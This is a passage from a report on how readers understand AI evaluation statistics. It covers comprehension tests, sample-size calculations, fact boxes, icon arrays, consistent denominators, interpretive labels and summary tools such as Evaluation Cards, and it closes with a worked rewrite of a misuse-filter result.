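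| 6. If 1,000 models had this overall rating and the ratings were right, how many would lead to serious harm within a year? | 1 to 10 | *None*: reads "low" as "no". *10 to 100*: misplaces the decimal point. *100 to 300*: replaces the stated range with a personal meaning of "low" |

The answer to question 4 is about 4%. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests are dangerous. A detection rate of 95% would have made the question a worse test, because the right answer would have been about 5%, which a confused reader could also reach by subtracting 95 from 100.

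In question 5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 5,000 deletions in a million tasks. The correct option is only "thousands", so a reader can choose it without knowing the rule.

Question 6 has a right answer only because the summary gives a range. If the summary said only "low", the researcher would have to ask the writer privately what probability she meant and compare readers' answers with that. The question also tests whether readers go by the label and ignore the number. In *Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products*, Weinstein (2001) argues that people who do not understand probabilities rely on other cues, such as the word "Light" on a cigarette packet.

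Someone who guessed every answer would average 1.5 out of 6 and would have about a 4% chance of getting four or more right. The researcher should also ask for a confidence rating after each question and a short explanation of the summary in the reader's own words. Nobody has tried these six questions on readers, so they would need pilot interviews and the same checks as the fairness test. A person may understand intervals but not base rates, so low internal consistency would not necessarily be a fault, and the six separate results would be more useful to an evaluator than the total.

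### Comparing two formats

A researcher can test whether a new format helps by randomly assigning each reader to one of two versions of the summary and asking everyone the same questions. Both versions must contain the same information. If only one stated the base rate, the experiment would test the effect of that extra fact as well as the format. The researcher should also choose the main question in advance, because one of the six questions could easily show a statistically significant difference by chance.

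The number of readers needed depends mostly on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected shares of correct answers with each format, a standard approximation for the number of people per format is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the formats are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For an expected 30% and 40%:

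*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

| Correct with old format | Correct with new format | People needed per format |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | About 1,370 |
| 30% | 40% | About 350 |
| 30% | 45% | About 160 |
| 30% | 50% | About 90 |

Many published experiments are too small to detect modest differences. *Cool but Counterproductive* tested static graphs of treatment risks against interactive graphs that people had to fill in. In one of three scenarios, 225 of 436 people with static graphs (52%) correctly identified the treatment with the higher risk of a side effect, compared with 165 of 377 with interactive ones (44%). Reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 630 people per format, by the formula above. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.03) but not after the researchers adjusted for numeracy (p = 0.08), and the other two scenarios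 showed no clear difference.

A result of "no significant difference" needs the same scrutiny. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found none among 407 people, but on a single right-or-wrong question, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more. Its recruitment is still worth copying, because half the participants had high numeracy and graph literacy and half had low, so each group could be analyzed separately. An ordinary sample of the public may include few people with high numeracy. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, 51% of the 1,300 UK adults tested fell in the lowest band of the Berlin Numeracy Test.

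Testing whether a format helps less numerate readers more than it helps numerate ones takes a much larger experiment than testing whether it helps readers overall. If half the sample is in each numeracy group, detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' gains takes roughly 2,800 people, about four times the 700 needed to detect a 10-point gain overall.

### Testing officials

Few studies of officials could recruit samples that large. The surveys of British MPs had about 100 respondents each. With 50 MPs per format, a researcher could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 28 percentage points, which would be an unusually large effect for a change of layout.

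A study needs fewer people if each official reads two summaries about different models, one in each format, because each person's answers can then be compared with her own. The order and the pairing of model and format are chosen at random. Suppose 25% of officials would answer the main question correctly only with the new format and 10% only with the old one. The study would need about 115 people in total, compared with about 320 if each person saw one format. But reading the first summary may teach people how to read the second.

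Officials may also refuse to take part because a poor score would embarrass them. Saha and colleagues told participants that the survey measured the quality of the description, not their abilities. The same assurance, with anonymous results, might persuade some officials, though probably not those least comfortable with numbers. Researchers could run the main comparison on graduates in other jobs and then check whether a smaller group of officials makes the same mistakes.

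Interviews can find those mistakes with very few people. If 30% of officials misread a phrase, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten interviewed will misread it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In the two small health studies, some users of the fertility tool did not know what counted as a "cycle", although the definition was on the screen, and one person who saw the diabetes display could not tell whether the risk was for ten years or a lifetime. Before publishing a summary, an evaluator could find similar gaps in it by asking ten officials to explain each figure aloud.

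## Formats, summaries and training that improve understanding

An evaluator who finds that readers misunderstand a report can change the document or teach the readers. Most trials of better documents come from medicine, where patients compare the benefits and harms of treatments. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies on the single task of comparing probabilities. Researchers have also tested a few AI-specific summaries, but they mostly measured whether people liked the summaries and worked faster with them.

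### Tables of benefits and harms

A fact box is a short table with a row for each benefit or harm and a column for each option. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested fact boxes on 2,305 UK residents. Participants read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. Some saw the results in a fact box and others read the same results in paragraphs. The box on ear infections showed, for instance, that 4 of 100 children who took a placebo had a ruptured eardrum, compared with 1 of 100 who took antibiotics.

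Everyone then answered 12 questions, and about 1,670 people returned roughly six weeks later.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
| At first, with the information in view | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Six weeks later, from memory | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Six weeks later, with the information in view again | 77.5% | 65.4% |

The initial gain of 10 percentage points is a little more than one extra correct answer out of 12. It probably comes from the layout, because both groups had the same content, whereas some earlier studies compared the fact box with a long drug leaflet that contained different information. The box barely helped people remember the information, so a minister who expects questions about an evaluation should take the table with her.

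The fact box did not change how many people would recommend the treatment, how much they trusted the information or how well informed they felt. This should reassure an evaluator who wants to inform a board without pushing it towards a decision. However, asking directors whether they feel informed would not have revealed the improvement in understanding.

Some readers mistook the counts for sample sizes. Of the 1,519 people who left comments, about 8% wrote about the sample size, and many of them complained that 100 or 1,000 patients were too few. The figures were rates from reviews of many more patients. Reporting an AI system's 1,800 successes in 2,000 attempts as "90 out of 100" could cause the same confusion, so the real number of attempts should appear nearby.

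A fact box may have no advantage over text that is already clear. In two experiments on breast cancer treatment, *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* found no significant differences in comprehension between several carefully designed formats. The researchers used blocks of text in the second experiment because no other format had done better in the first. Tables are therefore most likely to help where they replace dense paragraphs, which are common in AI developers' risk reports.

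### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100, with some shaded to show how many cases are affected. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, 10 of the 100 symbols are shaded. According to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, these grids often help people understand and remember risks better than numbers in text do, and there is some evidence that they help less numerate people most. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* notes that more numerate people tend to count the icons, while less numerate people tend to take in the grid as a whole. This may be why the grids help less numerate people, who can see that a tenth of the grid is shaded without doing any arithmetic.

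The evidence is less clear on whether icon arrays are better than other simple pictures. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, people answered correctly most often with a grid of 100 human figures, followed by a grid of 100 circles, plain words, and then the remaining graphics. But in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, a survey of people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, respondents understood bar graphs better than icon arrays. A systematic review of the two formats found that both improved comprehension and neither was clearly better.

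Asking readers which format they like is not a good way to choose one. Gaissmaier and colleagues found that the Spanish students they studied chose between formats largely by how attractive they were, not by how easy they were to understand. There is also no strong case for more elaborate graphics. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary based on a large review of health research, states its conclusion in its title.

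Icon arrays suit AI success rates and filter error rates better than catastrophic risks. A 1 in 10,000 chance would leave a grid of 100 symbols blank, and readers might conclude that the risk was zero. Showing that risk properly would take 10,000 symbols.

### Denominators and time spans

Many small choices about how to write a probability affect how easily people can compare it with another. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) presents the advice of nine specialists. It is not based on a systematic literature search, so its recommendations reflect expert judgement as well as experiments.

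Bonner and colleagues advise giving all the probabilities in a document the same denominator. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 in 25 harmless requests is worse than one that blocks 1 in 40, even though 25 is the smaller number. Writing the rates as "40 in 1,000" and "25 in 1,000" gives the worse filter the larger number. The "1 in x" form also makes risks seem slightly larger than other forms do. Bonner and colleagues describe this effect as small but consistent, and no more common among less numerate people.

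Test groups of unequal size can lead people to compare the number of cases while overlooking the group sizes, an error called denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes a study of this error by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, in which nationally representative samples in the United States and Germany judged treatments using results from groups of different sizes. AI evaluators often test a new model on more tasks than its predecessor, so they should convert both results to a common denominator and also report the actual totals.

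Round numbers also help. A review summarised in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* found that people understood 30 more easily than 29.6, and denominators such as 100 or 1,000 more easily than others. The choice between a percentage and a count seems to matter less for a single proportion. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* found no significant difference in comprehension between people who had to turn percentages into counts and those who had to do the reverse.

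A common denominator is harder to use for AI risks because they differ so much in size. A 2% chance of a minor error and a 0.001% chance of a disaster become 2,000 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. Very small probabilities are also hard to understand on their own. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the odds that people correctly reported a risk as a percentage were about three times as high for a 2% risk as for a 0.01% risk. Separate tables for common failures and rare disasters, each with its own denominator, might work better than a single table, but this is a guess.

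Reports should also use the same time span throughout. Readers tend to overlook the time span, so a risk stated over ten years looks larger than the same risk stated per year. A developer that reports accidents per month and misuse per year would make misuse look worse by comparison.

### Labels that interpret the figure

A director can read in a table that a filter missed 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests and still not know whether that is good. An interpretive label such as "poor" or "excellent" provides that judgement. Gleaves and Broniatowski cite work by Hibbard and Peters in which highlighting the meaning of information helped less numerate people understand it and make better decisions. Bonner and colleagues describe similar research in which labels were placed beside scores for the quality of medical care. People used the scores more when they were labelled, and less numerate people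 relied less on moods unrelated to the decision.

This power also makes labels risky. Telling people that a medical test result was "positive" or "abnormal" changed their beliefs and intentions more than showing them only the number. Labels can also help people understand whether uncertainty is high or low, yet still lead them to choices that conflict with their own values. Some newer studies found that even combining a verbal rating with a number can lead people to overestimate the risk.

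An AI developer that labels its own results has a stake in the reader's decision. It could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the cut-off for each label before running the test, so that readers could check whether the result met the cut-off for its label. A regulator could reduce the conflict further by choosing the cut-offs.

Comparing a risk with a familiar one is a less forceful way to interpret it for readers. In the COVID-19 study, the odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high when a scale compared the risk with that of flu as when people read text alone, although the 95% interval was wide, from 1.07 to 3.04. Bonner and colleagues report that less numerate people distinguished better between risk levels with a ladder of familiar risks, but that familiar scenarios did not help women distinguish between very small prenatal risks. There is no obvious familiar risk to compare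 with an AI catastrophe, and a developer could choose a comparison that makes its model look safer.

### Evaluation Cards

Developers, leaderboards and academics report AI results in incompatible ways, so the results often lack the context that a label or table would need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a free online tool of the same name that gathers these reports into a common record, combining information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. By June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models and about 102,000 results.

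The site shows a plain-language summary of each record by default, and readers can switch to a research view with more detail.

| Matter | Research view | Summary view |
|---|---|---|
| The tester did not report some settings | Lists the missing settings | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Scores for one model differ between test setups | Gives the gap and the settings that differed | Explains the problem in a short caveat |
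| How the score works | Gives the scoring rule, its range and any AI judge used | "Higher scores rank higher" |

The summary also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

The design draws on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 10. Most built or ran evaluations, and a few worked in government or on policy. The policy interviewees all said people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details. They also wanted to know who had reported a result. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to rerun the test.

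That detail is usually missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Showing these gaps helps officials, who can't see them from a single percentage on a leaderboard.

Reactions to the tool were generally positive, and one interviewee said it saved a huge amount of time. The interview guide included questions about whether the tool met people's needs and what seemed unclear, but none with right or wrong answers. Systematic usability testing is still to come, so it is unknown whether a legislator who reads "Higher scores rank higher" would realise that a one-point lead may be due to chance.

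The warning about conflicting scores appears when two scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of how many questions each test had, which the researchers acknowledge is a statistical weakness. Suppose two organisations each ask a model 100 questions, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If 5% means five percentage points, their scores will trigger the warning about a third of the time by chance. With 10,000 questions each, a three-point gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference in how they ran the tests, but no warning would appear.

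Automatic matching is another source of false warnings. The software has to recognise when different names refer to the same benchmark, and in a sample of 200 it was right 77.4% of the time. If it confuses two benchmarks, it may report a conflict between results from different tests. A researcher could trace the error in the detailed view, but someone reading only the summary would probably believe the warning.

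*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes "AI nutrition labels" that would summarise how models affect their users. In its tests, models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. That figure is a share of simulated conversations that the researchers designed to test for particular behaviours. A label would need to state this, because parents might otherwise think that nearly half of their child's conversations would be harmful.

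### Preference, speed and comprehension

The best-tested AI summary is a one-page card that lists a system's benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a longer report with the same kinds of information. Each of 235 participants read the card for one invented system and the report for another. One system identified supermarket customers by their faces, and the other read number plates in a car park. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

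| Group | People | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| US public | 105 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, which is a substantial practical benefit but weaker evidence that they understood the system better. Emails scored higher if they mentioned risks and safeguards, and participants could copy these from the card, which listed them side by side. Nobody asked participants what an accuracy figure meant or how many customers the system would misidentify. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

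In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested software that drafts a risk report for an AI model, using risks from similar models and past incidents. In an initial study, 50 developers compared its reports with the models' existing documentation. They rated the new reports higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.40), and 74% preferred them. They also rated the new reports higher for ease of understanding (4.17, compared with 3.75), but that difference was not statistically significant.

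In the main study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models and explained their choice. With the new reports, developers and designers gave significantly better explanations, which mentioned more risks. This is partly to be expected, since the new reports contained more risks. The reports had no significant effect on how long people took to decide.

Participants' confidence tended to fall after they read either kind of report. In some groups it fell further with the new reports, but that difference could have been due to chance. Rao and colleagues interpret the lower confidence as a sign of more careful thinking, and some participants' comments support this. However, the researchers deliberately chose models of similar quality, so neither was the correct choice and the study could not show whether people made better decisions.

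In both projects, the least technical group liked the new format most but did not benefit most. Members of the public preferred the card more often than the experts did, yet their email scores rose the least. Media professionals preferred the risk reports most often (70%) but were the only group whose explanations did not improve significantly. A developer that tests a new summary by asking laypeople for their opinion could easily overestimate how much it helps them.

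### Teaching the reader

Short courses can teach people to solve problems about false alarms. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) compared their computer tutorial on converting probabilities into natural frequencies with a tutorial on putting probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both helped people with new problems, but those who learned to use natural frequencies improved more at first and kept more of the improvement over time. This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that students who converted percentages into counts did far better than those who did not.

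The semester-long experiment with college students mentioned earlier suggests that broader numeracy training may have effects outside the classroom. But a semester is a long commitment for a company director, and students practising for an exam may learn more than an official at a workshop.

According to Bonner and colleagues, high numeracy benefits health and financial decisions mainly when people are also sufficiently confident with numbers. A course that embarrasses officials could therefore undo some of its own benefit. There were signs of such embarrassment in the fact box trial, where 15% of the people who left comments wrote about their own performance on the questions, and many seemed distressed or tried to justify a low score.

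A primer takes less time than a course. *Benchmarks 101*, published by the US organisation Aspen Digital in 2025, is a primer for policymakers, journalists and the public. It encourages readers to ask what a benchmark measures, who made it and why, and what its limitations are. Readers who asked these questions would avoid some of the misreadings of METR's chart. But the primer does not explain confidence intervals, and it reports no test of whether people interpret AI results better after reading it.

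Even a careful explanation can teach a misconception. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post by Canada's innovation and industry department, gives the clear example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. It then describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. But the research on repeat experiments showed that, on average, only about 83% of repeats fall inside the first 95% interval. A quick trial with readers, perhaps using the six questions suggested earlier, would show whether they took away the wrong idea.

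### The document or the reader?

It makes sense to improve the documents before training their readers, especially for the public summaries that California requires. A better document helps everyone as they read it, while a course helps only the people who attend and still remember it when a report arrives months later.

Training has an advantage over any format because the reader controls it. The developer usually writes the document and can leave out a base rate or choose a flattering comparison. A trained official may notice a missing base rate and ask for it, but she cannot calculate how many flags are correct until the developer provides it. Training therefore works best alongside rules about what a report must contain.

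The cost of training also depends on the audience. If the European code's safety chapter covers no more than 15 companies, as its drafters assumed, and each has a risk committee of five directors, a course would need to reach at most 75 directors, plus the officials who supervise those companies. Training millions of people among the public would cost much more.

Less numerate readers seem to gain most when they don't have to work out the figures for themselves. Hibbard and Peters found this when they highlighted what the figures meant. The fact box that Brick and colleagues tested may also have helped the least numerate most, but they had too few participants to be sure. When readers still have to calculate, the more numerate gain more, as Chapman and Liu found with natural frequencies.

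It is harder to say who gains more from training. Less numerate people have more to learn, but they may be more likely to avoid a course or lose confidence during it. More numerate people can probably learn the method faster. They still need some of the lessons, since accountants showed framing effects despite their skill with numbers. A course for a board should probably spend less time on arithmetic than on noticing what a percentage is a share of and what a report has left out.

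### An evaluation sentence rewritten

The following invented sentence has several of the faults that these studies address.

> *Illustration, before:* The new misuse filter is 97% robust to weapons prompts, compared with 92% for its predecessor, with a false positive rate of 1 in 50 (previously 1 in 40), so the residual risk is low.

A clearer version would start with a small table.

> *Illustration, after:* We sent each filter 1,000 requests for help with making a weapon and 1,000 harmless requests.

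| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests that it missed, of 1,000 | 80 | 30 |
| Harmless requests that it wrongly blocked, of 1,000 | 25 | 20 |

> Our service receives about a million requests a month, and we estimate that 1,000 of them ask for help with making a weapon. If these resemble our test requests, the new filter will miss about 30 a month. Because we tested only a sample of requests, the figure is probably between 20 and 40, and new kinds of attack could raise it further. Before the test, our board set a limit of 50 missed requests a month. The filter will block about 21,000 requests a month, about 970 of them weapons requests.

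Each change has some evidence behind it, nearly all of it from outside AI.

| Change | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A table replaces a string of figures | Brick and colleagues found about 10 percentage points more correct answers | UK adults reading about medical treatments |
| "Missed" and "wrongly blocked" replace technical terms | Shen and colleagues found that plain labels raised scores from 6.7 to 8.2 out of 11 | Online participants reading about a court algorithm |
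| All the test results are out of 1,000 | Bonner and colleagues recommend a consistent denominator | Expert review of health research |
| The report gives a monthly total | Bonner and colleagues recommend stating the time span and doing the calculation for the reader | Expert review of health research |
| Counts show how many blocked requests are real | Natural frequencies raised average success from 4% to 24% | Mostly invented medical problems |
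| A range accompanies the estimate | Van der Bles and colleagues found that numeric ranges cost little or no trust | Readers of official statistics and news |
| A limit set in advance replaces "low" | Hibbard and Peters found that highlighting meaning helped less numerate people | Health information; the advance limit is untested |

Including the range is the most debatable of these changes. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, while Bonner and colleagues advise caution because patients may find ranges hard to understand and may avoid a treatment whose effects are uncertain. For a board, that reluctance could be useful. A range of 20 to 80, for example, would have extended above the limit of 50 and given the directors a good reason to ask for more tests before approving the release.
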